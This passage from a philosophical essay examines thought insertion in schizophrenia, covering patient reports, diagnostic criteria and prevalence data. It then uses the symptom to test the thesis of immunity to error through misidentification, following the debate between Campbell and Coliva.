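# Thought insertion as a test of immunity to misidentification and of the mineness of experience

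## What patients with thought insertion report

Thought insertion is a symptom of psychosis. People who have it report that some of the thoughts in their minds are not their own, and usually that the thoughts belong to someone else. Doctors associate it mainly with schizophrenia, a severe disorder of thinking, perception and the sense of self, but it also occurs in other illnesses. Psychiatrists have described it since the early twentieth century. Philosophers have taken a close interest in it since the 1990s because the reports bear on how people know their own minds.

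Two reports recur throughout the literature. In 1992 the psychologist Christopher Frith quoted a patient who complained of thoughts such as "Kill God". "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't," said the patient, who attributed the thoughts to "this chap, Chris". In a 1970 paper by the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor, a woman reported that she looks out of the window and thinks the garden looks nice, and then the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, come into her mind. "He treats my mind like a screen," she said.

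*On Thought Insertion* (Hoerl, 2001) quotes two less clear-cut cases from a collection that Allison-Bolger published in 1999. In case 68, a man describes a thought that "felt like a piece of information". He wonders whether it is his and concludes, "I don't think that was mine". In case 89, a woman grants that she might well think the same thing herself, "but the feeling isn't the same", and the thought feels to her like another person's.

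All four patients place the thought in their own minds and know its content. None claims to have read another person's mind from a distance. Yet each denies, or comes close to denying, that the thought is their own. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi (2019), in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*, point out that this combination explains the distress, since other people's thoughts do little harm if they stay in other people's minds.

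### Its place in psychiatry

The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers described patients to whom thoughts came like an inspiration from elsewhere. They heard no one speak these thoughts and did not feel that anyone was forcing them to think, but they experienced the thoughts as not their own. Kurt Schneider later included thought insertion in his list of eleven first-rank symptoms, which he considered especially indicative of schizophrenia. Sterzer and colleagues (2016), in *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance*, cite a count on which seven of the eleven are disturbances in the experience of self, where patients feel that other people directly influence what they think, feel or do. Schneider wrote that the barrier between self and surroundings had become permeable.

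The list of first-rank symptoms shaped diagnosis for decades. Under the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10) and the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM-III and DSM-IV), one first-rank symptom was enough for a diagnosis of schizophrenia (Townsend and De Giorgi, 2019, *The tail wagging the dog*). DSM-5 and ICD-11 no longer give these symptoms special status, and the evidence supports the change. In a Cochrane review of 21 studies that Townsend and De Giorgi discuss, first-rank symptoms as a group identified 57% of patients with schizophrenia, but about a quarter of patients with other psychoses also had them.

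Thought insertion remains in the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia. *Classification and Diagnosis of Schizophrenia or Other Primary Psychotic Disorders* (Gaebel, Kerst and Stricker, 2020) lists experiences of influence, passivity or control among the core symptoms of schizophrenia in ICD-11. Gaebel chaired the working group that revised the ICD-11 chapter. According to the clinical reference BMJ Best Practice, at least one of a patient's qualifying symptoms must come from a core group of four, and the experience of having thoughts placed in one's mind falls within that group.

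The diagnostic manuals differ on whether thought insertion is a belief or an experience. The DSM-5 text on the publisher's DSM Library lists it among the bizarre delusions, as a belief that alien thoughts have entered one's mind. The ICD-11, as reproduced in CISMeF's *Thought insertion*, defines it as an "experience that certain thoughts are being placed in one's mind". Under the wider ICD-11 category, reproduced in World Of Taxonomy's *Experiences of influence, passivity, and control*, patients may or may not also have a delusional belief that explains the experience.

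Humpston and Broome, in *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion*, defend a view close to that of ICD-11. They think a strange experience usually comes first, and that the delusion, where there is one, is the patient's attempt to make sense of it. This matters to philosophers because, if patients are describing an experience, something about the thought's presence in the mind has changed, and a theory of self-knowledge has to allow for it. A false belief about where a thought came from would not require such a change, since the thought itself could still feel ordinary.

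### How common it is

The most detailed figures come from an Australian survey of people in public treatment for psychosis, which Badcock (2015) presents in *A Neuropsychological Approach to Auditory Verbal Hallucinations and Thought Insertion*. Interviewers asked about current and lifetime symptoms. Among those with schizophrenia, 14.9% had thought insertion at the time of the interview. The lifetime figures for thought insertion and hallucinated voices were as follows.

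| Diagnosis | Patients | Thought insertion, lifetime | Voices, lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 857 | 32.6% | 74.7% |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 293 | 40.6% | 71.0% |
| Bipolar disorder with psychosis | 319 | 20.4% | 40.1% |
| Depressive psychosis | 81 | 25.9% | 46.9% |
| All psychoses surveyed | 1,825 | 28.5% | 60.7% |

Other methods give different figures. In an older international study by Sartorius and colleagues, which Badcock also cites, between 25% and 42% of patients with schizophrenia reported inserted thoughts, depending on the country. In *Investigating the relationship between thought interference, somatic passivity and outcomes in patients*, Magrangeas, Kolliakou and colleagues (2022) used software to search the clinical notes of 9,323 people with schizophrenia and related psychoses in south London, and found thought insertion recorded for 10.7% within three months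 of first contact with the service. A low figure is to be expected, because a symptom enters the notes only if a clinician elicits it and writes it down, and three months is much shorter than a lifetime.

Figures for the general population deserve more suspicion. Badcock cites a study by Rössler and colleagues in which 22.6% of 20- and 21-year-olds reported "having thoughts that are not your own" in the previous four weeks, while only 3.2% reported auditory hallucinations. That makes inserted thoughts seven times as common as voices, whereas among patients voices are about twice as common as inserted thoughts. Badcock allows that healthy respondents may have a different kind of experience in mind, though she is somewhat reassured by studies that checked such questionnaires against interviews. The reversal still suggests that many of these young people were reporting something milder, perhaps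 a tune they could not get out of their heads or an opinion they had picked up from a friend.

### What the stock examples leave out

Henriksen and colleagues object to philosophers building theories on the Frith and Mellor cases, not to the examples themselves. Each case displays only some features of the symptom. Both patients describe thoughts that come in from outside and have a named author, and Mellor's patient adds that there are no other thoughts in her mind, but none of these features holds generally.

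Some patients have alien thoughts without feeling them enter. When an interviewer asked one man with schizophrenia whether alien thoughts were ever inserted into his head, he said no. Further questions showed that he did have alien thoughts, but they were simply there. Henriksen and colleagues suspect that he had rejected the word "inserted". At the other extreme, they mention a patient who said he could physically feel the thoughts come in and could point to the spot. A theory that explains only a sense of entry does not account for the first man's experience.

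Patients often also cannot say who the author of the thoughts is. One woman had thoughts about death that she was sure were not hers, but she could not work out whose they were or who gave them to her. A man believed that "someone or something" in a real world beyond this unreal one was putting thoughts into his head. Humpston and Broome describe posts from online mental health forums. One user asks whether it still counts as thought insertion if you do not know who is inserting the thoughts. Another was equally sure that the thoughts did not come from other people and that they did not come from him or her, and wrote that they came from "something else in my mind".

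Cases like these support Hoerl's remark that patients are typically much surer that a thought is not theirs than they are about anyone else's part in it. But some patients are unsure even that the thought is not theirs. The man in case 68 wonders "if that's me" before he decides. The woman in case 89 says the thought sometimes seems to be her own. When an interviewer asked her directly whether she had other people's thoughts in her head, she said that she possibly did, but that she did not think of them in that way. According to Humpston and Broome, the symptom usually begins like this, with disorientation and uncertainty about whose thoughts these are, and conviction comes later, if at all.

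Patients also differ over what makes a thought seem alien. One man found his alien thoughts "very different from my usual thoughts", called them solemn, and believed that God had sent them. For the woman in case 89, the content could have been her own and only the feeling differed. Henriksen and colleagues describe another patient, intelligent and reflective, who could not tell whether the strangeness lay in the content of the thoughts or in how they appeared to him. Episodes last from minutes to years, and most patients still have ordinary thoughts of their own during them.

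### Neighbouring symptoms

Hearing voices is the experience most similar to thought insertion. A person who hears a voice say "Isn't he stupid, he never gets anything right" (one of Badcock's examples) experiences some of the qualities of sound, such as loudness and tone, which inserted thoughts usually lack. Inserted thoughts also occur in the patient's own mind, whereas patients locate voices inside the head, outside it, or both.

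In practice, thought insertion can be hard to distinguish from hearing voices. Some people describe voices that make no sound, and some describe inserted thoughts as inner voices. *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*, the introduction to a collection on the subject, suggests that an inserted thought and what the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler called a "soundless voice" could be a single experience that different people describe differently. The Australian figures do not rule this out, since inserted thoughts might look rarer partly because more people use the word "voice". But the suggestion covers only soundless voices, and most hallucinated voices have sound.

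With influenced or "made" thinking, the patient feels that an outside force controls the thinking but still counts the thought as their own. One man told his psychiatrists that "great forces" were at work against his thinking, but that his thoughts were still his. The woman with the thoughts about death would not have called those thoughts hers. Researchers define thought insertion differently. Saddichha (2010) gives a narrow definition, on which the patient experiences the thoughts as not their own, and a wide one that also includes thoughts under outside control. The wide definition takes in more cases, but some of them will not help a philosopher looking for disowned thoughts.

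Obsessional thoughts are also unwelcome and hard to dismiss. The idea of dropping his baby may come back to a new father many times a day, and it may horrify him, largely because he takes the thought to be his own. Explaining why intrusion alone does not lead people to disown a thought is a problem for several theories of thought insertion.

Hoerl uses an experiment to show that obsessional and schizophrenic patients reason differently. Participants saw coloured beads drawn from one of two jars, one holding, say, 85 pink beads and 15 green, the other the reverse, and asked for as many draws as they needed to decide which jar it was. In a 1976 study, obsessional patients asked for 8.86 draws on average, compared with 4.8 for healthy participants. In a 1991 study, patients with schizophrenia asked for only 2.38, compared with 5.38 for healthy participants. Hoerl thinks obsessional patients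 cannot settle whether a possibility is true but still treat it as theirs to consider, while patients with schizophrenia tend to find the matter already settled. He admits that the task tests only reasoning about probabilities, so it provides little direct evidence about why anyone disowns a thought.

In thought withdrawal and thought broadcast, thoughts seem to pass out of the patient's mind rather than into it. A training film for clinicians, Symptom Media's *ICD 10. Mr. Smith, schizophrenia spectrum* (2018), portrays withdrawal through a young man who believes that a powerful god is "stealing" his thoughts. In broadcast, the patient's thoughts become accessible to others, according to the ICD-11 definition in CISMeF's *Thought broadcasting*. For example, a woman on a bus might be certain that the other passengers know what she is thinking. Humpston and Broome observe that, however frightening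 these experiences are, the thoughts remain the patient's own. The young man's complaint of theft implies that he regards the stolen thoughts as his.

### Taking a report seriously and taking it literally

Some philosophers hold that respecting patients means taking their descriptions at face value. Alexandre Billon, whom Henriksen and colleagues quote, made this a rule. If a patient says a current thought is not his, then the thought is not subjective, meaning it lacks the first-personal character conscious thoughts normally have. Thomas Metzinger and Timothy Lane also take the reports at face value.

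Henriksen and colleagues reply with two patients who denied hearing voices. One was convinced that the voices she heard came from real people on the other side of the globe. The other insisted that he was not insane, and complained that he heard his neighbours talking about him around the clock. Both were hallucinating, but their denials were sincere because they understood "hearing voices" differently from clinicians. Similarly, a patient who says "this thought is not mine" need not mean that he lacks a sense of ownership as philosophers define it. He might mean that he did not produce the thought, that it is out of character, that he rejects it, or that it feels foreign in a way he cannot describe.

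Patients' descriptions also change over time. Many begin by saying it is as if someone else had generated the thought. Later they may drop the "as if" and come to believe that someone else did. Humpston and Broome add that patients have reasons to choose their words carefully, since a clinician may not believe someone who says "as if" and may call someone who speaks with conviction deluded. Nobody can now tell whether the patient in Mellor's example meant the screen as a figure of speech or almost literally. Some patients with schizophrenia do report seeing their thoughts like subtitles and having to read them to find out what they are thinking.

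Taking a report seriously, then, means asking the patient for further examples and reading the answers alongside the rest of the patient's experience and history, without setting the report aside. Henriksen and colleagues are right that a literal reading needs an argument, but so does any other reading, including their own view that even inserted thoughts are present to the patient in a first-personal way. Philosophers have often had only a sentence or two from a stranger's case notes, which is rarely enough to decide between these readings.

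Read literally, the reports seem to conflict with two philosophical claims. The first is that someone who knows of a thought by introspection, the direct, first-person way of knowing one's current mental states, cannot be wrong about whose thought it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The second is that every experience comes to its subject as his or her own, which defenders of the claim call the "for-me-ness" of experience.

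## What immunity to error through misidentification means

Suppose a woman in a waiting room glances at a mirror, sees a pair of crossed legs and thinks, "My legs are crossed." The legs in the mirror belong to the man next to her. She is right that somebody's legs are crossed and wrong only about whose they are. Now suppose she has the same thought with her eyes shut, going by how her legs feel from the inside. She could still be wrong, because her left calf might only be brushing against her right knee. But it is hard to see how she could be right that somebody's legs are crossed and wrong only about whose they are.

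*Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* (Coliva and Palmira 2024) opens its survey of the debate with a pair of cases like this. The judgement based on the mirror involves an error through misidentification, while the judgement with the same content based on bodily feeling seems immune to that error.

### Wittgenstein's two uses of "I"

The debate goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's Blue Book, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s. Wittgenstein distinguished the use of "I" "as object" from its use "as subject". His examples of the use as object include "I have grown six inches" and "I have a bump on my forehead". To make such a judgement, he thought, a speaker has to recognise a particular person, and recognition can go wrong. After an accident, a man might see a broken arm and take it for his own when it is his neighbour's. Examples of the use as subject include "I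 think it will rain" and "I have toothache". Here the speaker does not have to recognise anyone, and Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsense to ask people with toothache whether they were sure it was theirs.

Wittgenstein argued that a man who says "I have toothache" does not recognise anyone as the person in pain, so his words are no more about a particular person than a moan is. Elizabeth Anscombe went further in 1975 and argued that "I" never refers to anything. Few philosophers have followed them. Sydney Shoemaker agreed that people do not recognise themselves when they say they are in pain, but he thought that "I" still refers to them. To recognise someone as myself, I have to accept that this person is me, and I can only do that if I can already think about myself. Some self-reference must therefore come before any recognition of oneself.

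Shoemaker also named the phenomenon and first defined it, in a 1968 paper. A statement "a is F" is open to error through misidentification relative to "a" if the speaker could know that some particular thing is F but wrongly assert that a is F "because, and only because", he takes that thing to be a. A statement is immune if this could not happen. The words "relative to" are needed because a sentence can be open to the error relative to one term and immune relative to another. A man who says from memory "I saw John yesterday" may have seen John's twin, but he cannot in the same way have mistaken someone else for himself.

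Shoemaker credited the idea to Wittgenstein, as have most later writers. But Wiseman (2019) argues in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification* that Wittgenstein's work contains no version of the thesis. Later philosophers have worked with Shoemaker's notion, whoever is right about the Blue Book.

### Grounds, mistakes and the reference of "I"

Whether a judgement is immune depends on its grounds, meaning whatever leads the person to make it and would explain why they made it, even if they never reasoned it through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* gives the example of Smith, who may know by introspection that he is jealous. Or he may overhear his analyst say "Smith is jealous" and conclude that he is, when the analyst was talking about a different Smith. His judgement "I am jealous" is immune when he bases it on introspection but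 open to misidentification when he bases it on the remark.

Immune judgements can still be false, because immunity rules out only a mistake about who feels or sees something. Someone who complains of toothache may really have a pain in the gums, and someone who thinks they are in pain may only be feeling cold. A driver who thinks "I see a barn" may be looking at a painted front with nothing behind it. People can also be wrong about their own thoughts, for instance by taking a supposition for a belief. Patients with schizophrenia could therefore make any number of such introspective mistakes without threatening immunity.

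Immunity is easy to confuse with the guarantee that a speaker who uses "I" refers to herself. On the usual view, this guarantee holds because "I" refers to whoever uses it, though there are odd cases, such as a note reading "I am not here now" that someone leaves on the door of a colleague who is off sick. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher confused the two in the glossary of a 2000 article on the self, where he defined immunity as a speaker's inability to be mistaken about the person she refers to when she uses "I" of herself.

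A speaker who uses "I" is guaranteed to refer to herself and to know that she does, but she can still misidentify herself. In a case from Coliva and Palmira, a woman sees a reflection in a shop window, takes it for her own and says "I have a bump on my forehead", but the person with the bump is someone else. Her "I" still refers to her, and she knows that it does. Her statement is false only because "I" refers to her and not to the person in the window. Annalisa Coliva calls this guarantee the "real guarantee" and points out that it covers every use of "I", whereas only some judgements about oneself are immune to error through misidentification.

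Immunity also does not require the word "I". Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, imagines a speaker who calls himself "De Gaulle" and announces that De Gaulle intends to take France out of NATO. No rule of language guarantees that a person who uses that name refers to himself. Yet if the speaker knows of the intention in the ordinary first-person way, he cannot have found an intention and mistaken its owner for himself. According to Shoemaker, this is so even if he is wrong about his own name.

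Thought insertion does not threaten the guarantee that "my" refers to the speaker. When Frith's patient said that it was "just like my mind working", "my" referred to him, and nothing suggests that he doubted this, since his doubts were about the thought. If his report raises a problem, it is for immunity to error through misidentification.

### Taking one thing for another

Shoemaker's definition describes an error that philosophers now call de re misidentification. The error begins with a belief about a particular thing ("de re" is Latin for "about the thing"). The woman in the waiting room makes this error as follows.

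1. She believes, correctly, that the legs of the person she sees in the mirror are crossed.
2. She believes, wrongly, that this person is herself.
3. She concludes that her own legs are crossed.

More generally, an error through misidentification occurs when someone judges that a is F because they believe that b is F and that b is a, but b is not a. A judgement that does not rest on such an identification is immune to this error. That explains the difference between the two ways of judging how one's legs are positioned, since the woman with her eyes shut does not first notice a person with crossed legs and then decide that this person is herself.

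An error through misidentification can still lead to a true conclusion, because the error lies in what the judgement rests on. McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, describes someone who sees a woman looking at a barn, mistakes her for Lisa, and judges that Lisa sees a barn. Lisa is in fact looking at a barn somewhere else, so the judgement is true, but only by luck. Similarly, the woman in the waiting room might have had her own legs crossed all along.

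### Picking out the wrong thing

In 1999 James Pryor argued that people can misidentify something without first having a particular thing in mind. His example is a man who smells skunk in his garden and sees several animals rummaging. None of them has a skunk's white stripes, but the man believes that some skunks have no stripes. He goes closer, sniffs, and decides that the smallest animal is a skunk. There are several skunks in the garden, but the small animal is not one of them.

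The smell entitles the man to believe that there is a skunk in the garden, but not that any particular animal is a skunk. He starts from the general belief that something in the garden is a skunk and then picks out the wrong animal, an error Pryor called which-misidentification. The woman, by contrast, started from a particular person, the man in the mirror, and confused him with herself.

Shoemaker had noticed a similar case in 1970 but decided not to count it as an error through misidentification. Jones says "You are a fool", and a bystander wrongly thinks that Jones means him. The bystander knows that Jones called someone a fool, but he does not know whom. Pryor thought that immunity to errors like this was the more interesting kind.

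Pryor's definition of that immunity relies on the idea of undercutting evidence, which removes the support for a belief without supporting its opposite. Palmira, in *Immunity, Thought Insertion, and The First-Person Concept*, illustrates this by adding detail to the skunk case. The man believes that stripeless skunks exist because his friend Gustav told him about them. Then Alice tells him that Gustav is unreliable about what animals look like. The man no longer has good reason to think that the small animal is a skunk, although Alice has given him no reason to think that it isn't. The smell still gives him just as good a reason to believe that there is a skunk around. If a vet had examined the animal and said it was a cat, that would have been overriding evidence, which supports the opposite belief.

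A judgement "a is F", made on certain grounds, is immune to which-misidentification if no evidence could undercut the support those grounds give to "a is F" without also undercutting the support they give to "something is F". The man's judgement about the small animal is not immune in this sense.

The original grounds themselves must support the judgement that remains. Joel Smith objected in 2006 that even introspective judgements would fail a test of this kind. A woman judges "I see a barn", and a reliable informant tells her that her impression of a barn comes from another person, who is looking at one now. She gives up her judgement and concludes only that someone sees a barn. McGlynn replies that she believes this because the informant told her. If new information could fill the gap, nearly any judgement would fail, and the test would reveal nothing about the person's original grounds.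 Palmira insists on undercutting evidence for this reason.

Pryor held that which-immunity is more demanding than de re immunity, so a judgement immune to which-misidentification is also immune to de re misidentification. This is because anyone who knows that b is F also knows that something is F, and can go on to pick out the wrong thing. Yet he also denied that an ordinary de re error, such as mistaking a blue-coated man with a gun for Sam, is a which-misidentification. *Which-Object Misidentification* points to a tension between these claims and recommends that Pryor treat de re errors as one variety of which-misidentification. That repair seems sensible, and the skunk case doesn't conflict with it.

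Coliva doubts that Pryor discovered a separate kind of error. In 2006 she reconstructed the skunk case so that it has the same form as the mirror case.

1. The animal responsible for this smell is a skunk.
2. This small animal is the animal responsible for this smell.
3. This small animal is a skunk.

The mistake is now a false identification in the second step. The case is unusual only in that the man thinks of the skunk by description, as whatever is causing the smell, whereas the woman in the waiting room could see the man in the mirror. Coliva regards this difference as superficial.

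One reply uses an example of Crispin Wright's. A traveller lost in a desert finds footprints, takes them for his own and concludes that he is going round in circles. McGlynn thinks the traveller simply infers that the prints must be his, since they are about his size and nobody else is likely to be out there. Coliva thinks he identifies himself with the person who made them. Both descriptions seem natural, and the example does not show which is right.

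McGlynn objects more convincingly that Coliva's first two steps refer to "the animal responsible for this smell", as though there were only one. The man has no reason to think so, and in Pryor's story there are several skunks. Coliva could change the wording to "one of the animals responsible for this smell", but the second step would then only place the small animal in a group, rather than identify one thing with another. Pryor's case therefore seems to differ in form from de re misidentification, whether or not the difference is deep. This matters for thought insertion because Ivan Hu and Michele Palmira disagree about whether disowned thoughts are cases of which-misidentification.

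### Memories of someone else's past

Philosophers have mostly used memory to argue about how strong the immunity of an immune judgement is. Shoemaker considers a man who says, from memory, "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The man may have misremembered, but if his memory is full and accurate, he cannot be wrong only in thinking that the person he remembers shouting was himself. Had he said that John shouted it, he could have been wrong in this way, because the person who shouted might only have looked and sounded like John. Shoemaker holds that memory preserves immunity, so if a judgement was immune in the present tense, the later judgement from memory is immune too. But if the man judged that he was blushing only from a face he saw in a mirror, he may have been looking at his double, and his later judgement from memory carries the same risk of error.

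Shoemaker then asked what would happen if people could have something like memories of other people's lives. He called this quasi-memory, which is like remembering except that the person who had the original experience need not be the person who now seems to remember it. Morgan, in *Memory without identity*, describes one way this might happen. A man has a vivid memory of meeting a dog. Surgeons remove the part of his brain that stores it and graft it into a woman's brain. She now seems to remember the meeting from the inside, as the one who met the dog, and she judges "I met a dog". Someone did meet a dog, much as she seems to remember it, but it was the man, not her.

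For Shoemaker, this would be an error through misidentification. Nobody has performed such an operation, and in fact everyone who seems to remember an event accurately from the inside was there. Judgements from memory are therefore immune only given how things actually are, which philosophers call de facto immunity. Logical immunity holds in every possible circumstance. Morgan thinks that de facto immunity should hardly be called immunity. He compares it to calling the Moon de facto immune from the spread of Covid-19, which does not imply that the Moon is immune.

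The same reasoning applies to the woman with her eyes shut. If her nerves carried signals from another person's legs, she might feel crossed legs and be wrong only about whose they were. Many philosophers conclude that judgements based on bodily feeling are at best de facto immune.

Gareth Evans rejected this line of argument in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He accepted that strange causes could make a judgement from memory false, but denied that the mistake would be one of identification. Evans held that for it to seem to the woman, through memory, that somebody met a dog "just is" for it to seem to her that she did, so she does not separately work out who it was. If she learned about the operation and retreated to the belief that somebody met a dog, Evans thought she would be guessing, because her apparent memory supported nothing if it did not support the belief about her. On his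 view, judgements from memory and from bodily feeling are logically immune.

Pryor used which-misidentification to defend Shoemaker. He granted that the woman does not confuse herself with someone else she has in mind, since she may not know that the donor exists. But suppose she learns that some of her apparent memories are quasi-memories, and that none of her apparent memories of meeting dogs come from her own past. In Pryor's view, she then loses her support for "I met a dog" but keeps her support for "someone met a dog". Daniel Morgan replied that the new information may itself be what supports the belief that someone met a dog. The same difficulty arose for Smith's barn example, and it is a serious one for Pryor.

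Coliva has tried to do justice to both sides by distinguishing the grounds of a judgement from its background presuppositions, which are propositions that the judgement depends on although they are not among its grounds. In an example of Wright's, a man looks out of the window and judges that there is a jay in the crab apple tree. If someone asked him why he thought so, he would mention what he can see, but not that his eyes are working or that nobody has painted a lifelike jay on the glass. Yet if he came to doubt either of these, he would have to withdraw his judgement.

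Coliva applies this to memory. The woman who judges "I met a dog" does not reason from the premise that she is the person whose past the apparent memory comes from, and she would not cite that premise if challenged. But if she came to doubt it, she could not rationally go on believing that she had met the dog. So the identification is not among her grounds, as Evans said, but it is a background assumption that could in principle be false, as Shoemaker's argument requires.

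Morgan objects that this test for background presuppositions is too broad. Anyone who judges that a is F would have to reconsider if they came to doubt that a was the thing whose being F had led them to the judgement, so even "I am in pain" would presuppose an identification. He adapts a case from Smith in which another person, whenever he is in pain, presses a button that makes a woman itch, and she mistakes the itch for a pain. If she learned that his pain had caused her itch, she would withdraw "I am in pain" but could still say that someone was in pain. Morgan takes it as obvious that she has not misidentified anyone. He concludes that the woman with the grafted memory has not done so either, and that judgements from memory and from introspection are both logically immune.

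This argument requires the two cases to be more alike than they are. The woman with the itch has a sensation of her own and is wrong about what kind of sensation it is. The woman with the grafted memory seems to remember meeting a dog, and the meeting took place much as she seems to remember it, but it happened to somebody else. She has not misdescribed an event in her own past, so her mistake does look like a mistake about who met the dog. Morgan may well be right that Coliva's test is too generous, but Shoemaker's example has some force without the test.

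### The claim about introspection

Whatever they thought about memory, Wittgenstein, Anscombe, Shoemaker and Evans agreed that introspective judgements about oneself are immune to error through misidentification. Palmira calls this view the Introspective Immunity Thesis. It covers every judgement in which people attribute a current mental state to themselves on the basis of introspection alone, such as "I am thinking that it will rain", so one genuine counterexample would refute it. It does not cover judgements that rest partly on something else, such as an analyst's opinion. On the usual reading, which Coliva and Palmira defend, the immunity is logical, so no brain surgery, crossed nerves or illness could produce a counterexample.

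The main argument for the thesis is that being introspectively aware of a mental state amounts to having it. Shoemaker wrote that a person who is aware of feeling pain is "tautologically" aware that the pain is their own. In 2003 Coliva illustrated this with two people, X and Y. If X were introspectively aware of Y's pain, X would feel pain, and the pain would be X's own. Likewise, if X were introspectively aware of Y's belief that it is sunny, X would believe that it is sunny.

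Introspection differs here from memory and bodily feeling. Legs and past events belong to people independently of who feels or remembers them. If a woman felt the position of someone else's legs, they would still be someone else's, because legs are hers only if they belong to her body. If she seemed to remember someone else's meeting with a dog, it would still be someone else's meeting. According to Coliva, mental states don't have this independence. If a telepath caused the thought "the garden looks nice" to occur in the woman's mind, the thought would be hers simply because she was the one thinking it, even though it came from the telepath.

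Defenders of the thesis disagree about whether introspective judgements involve an identification. Shoemaker and Coliva say there is none, even in the background. Christopher Peacocke allows that a person may rely on the identification "I am the thinker of this thought", but holds that it is true a priori, or knowable without evidence about how the world happens to be. Either view makes the immunity logical. A critic therefore has to show both that introspective judgements presuppose some such identification and that it could be false.

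*Awareness and identification of self*, a chapter on the theory that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it, supports part of this criticism. It argues that people's awareness of their conscious states involves some identification of the self. That would count against Shoemaker and Coliva's version of the thesis but would not by itself refute Peacocke's, since no error can arise from an identification that cannot be false.

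Aidan McGlynn has proposed a more sweeping revision, on which every judgement about oneself is in principle open to misidentification and introspective judgements are just the least likely to go wrong. Coliva and Palmira reply that safety from error cannot be what makes a judgement immune, because an immune judgement can still be false: the person may be wrong about which state they are in. McGlynn would also have to explain why the remaining risk concerns who is in the state and not which state it is. The objection seems right, because his proposal is about how safe a judgement is from error in general, while immunity is protection from misidentification in particular.

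The argument from awareness is more convincing for pain than for thought. To feel a pain is to have it, and it is hard to imagine what more having it could involve. But thinking is also something people do, as when they work out sums or plan journeys, and it is at least natural to say that a thought belongs to the person who produced it. Coliva's argument works only if a thought's presence in a person's mind is enough to make it theirs, whoever or whatever produced it. John Campbell denied this in 1999, citing thought insertion as evidence.

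## Campbell's counterexample and Coliva's reply

John Campbell set out his argument in *Schizophrenia, the Space of Reasons, and Thinking as a Motor Process* (1999). A man who judges "I see a comet" does not first find out who is seeing something and then what that person sees, so Campbell concluded that the man can be wrong only about what he sees. A patient with thought insertion, however, seems to be wrong about who is thinking. Campbell wrote that the patient is "right about which thoughts they are, but wrong about whose thoughts they are" (quoted in Byrne's *Topics in the Philosophy of Mind*, 2007). With Campbell's later additions, the argument runs as follows.

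1. The patient knows the inserted thought by introspection.
2. His report that the thought is not his own is a broadly rational response to a strange experience, so the report must make sense.
3. The report makes sense only if owning a thought has two strands: being its author, the person who produced it, and being its recipient, the person in whose mind it is introspectively present.
4. The patient is both author and recipient of the thought, but he believes that someone else is its author.
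5. So a person can know a thought by introspection and be wrong about whose it is.

Frith's patient, who attributed the thought "Kill God" to Chris, illustrates the steps. He knew of the thought in the way he would know that he was thinking about lunch, not by overhearing Chris or guessing from Chris's face. That is why he said it was just like his own mind working.

The second step reflects a wider approach to delusions. Coliva and Palmira place Campbell among researchers who explain them as broadly rational responses to very unusual experiences. To explain the experience itself, Campbell drew on Frith's theory that the brain monitors its own thinking. On this theory, when the monitoring fails, a person has a thought without the usual sense of having produced it. A man who finds "Kill God" in his mind under those conditions has some reason to conclude that he did not produce it, and to wonder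 who did.

If "my thought" meant only "a thought in my mind", the patient would contradict himself by saying that the thought is in his mind but is not his. Campbell thought this reading was easy to fall into but mistaken. In Palmira's terms, the patient reports that he is "recipient-thinking" the thought while Chris is "author-thinking" it. This report is consistent, but it is false because the patient produced the thought himself, without any involvement from Chris.

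### Author and recipient

In *The Ownership of Thoughts* (2002), his reply to Coliva, Campbell describes a view he once held, the Introspectionist account, on which a mental state is mine if I am the one who can ascribe it to myself. This would directly explain immunity to misidentification, since nobody could introspect a thought and find that it belonged to someone else. He came to think the account too simple, because people also regard the owner of a thought as the person who brought that particular thought into existence.

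Campbell compares thoughts to signatures. Asking whose signature is on a cheque means asking who made the marks. A forger can make marks that look exactly like mine, but they are not my signature, because I did not write them. Campbell is talking about a particular occurrence of a thought, not its content. A woman may take all her political opinions from a newspaper and echo a columnist when she thinks that taxes are too high, but she still formed that occurrence of the thought herself. Campbell compares such cases to taking dictation, where one person decides what the notes will say and another writes them down.

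Byrne doubts that the ownership of thoughts has two strands. The owner of a belief is just the person who believes it. She may have played a special part in forming the belief, but this does not give her a second kind of ownership. Byrne sees no reason to treat thoughts differently, especially as so many of them come unbidden. He grants that if someone can introspect a thought, it is presumably hers, "at least contingently". But on his view this is a way to find a thought's owner and does not explain what owning a thought consists in.

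Patients who disown feelings raise a further difficulty for the idea of an author. Philosophers usually discuss thoughts, but Pickard, in *Schizophrenia and the Epistemology of Self-Knowledge*, quotes a patient from Mellor's paper who cried and looked unhappy but said, "it's not me who's unhappy". The patient explained that others were projecting unhappiness onto the patient's brain. Another patient attributed a sudden impulse to empty a urine bottle over the dinner trolley to the X-ray department. People do not ordinarily produce unhappiness in the way they produce a signature. Campbell could say that a person's feelings, like their thoughts, arise from their own beliefs and desires, and that the author is whoever has those beliefs and desires. That is a reasonable extension, but it departs from the ordinary idea of an author as the person who produces something.

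According to Byrne's notes, Campbell held that if the two strands really could separate, the idea of a unitary person would begin to disintegrate. He traced the problem to the word "I", which refers to whoever produced it. Suppose that Chris's beliefs and desires produced the thought "I am tired" in the patient's mind. By that rule, the thought would be about Chris's tiredness, although it occurred in the patient's stream of consciousness. A patient who believes that this is happening to him is bound to feel some uncertainty about his own uses of "I". Campbell therefore agreed that the reports are strained but denied that they are contradictory.

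### Coliva's reply

Coliva replied in 2002 with *Thought Insertion and Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, published in an issue of *Philosophy, Psychiatry, & Psychology* that also included Campbell's answer and her response to it. She defends the logical immunity of introspective judgements, so she has to show that misidentification is impossible in these cases, not merely that it never happens.

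A counterexample would need a judgement that rests, at least in the background, on an identity such as "I am the thinker of this thought", and it would have to be possible for that identity to be false.

Coliva thinks that introspective judgements do not rest on an identity in the first place. If one did, the identity still could not be false, for a reason that goes like this:

1. Anyone who is introspectively aware of a thought is thinking it.
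2. Anyone who is thinking a thought has it as her own.
3. So nobody can be introspectively aware of a thought that is not her own.

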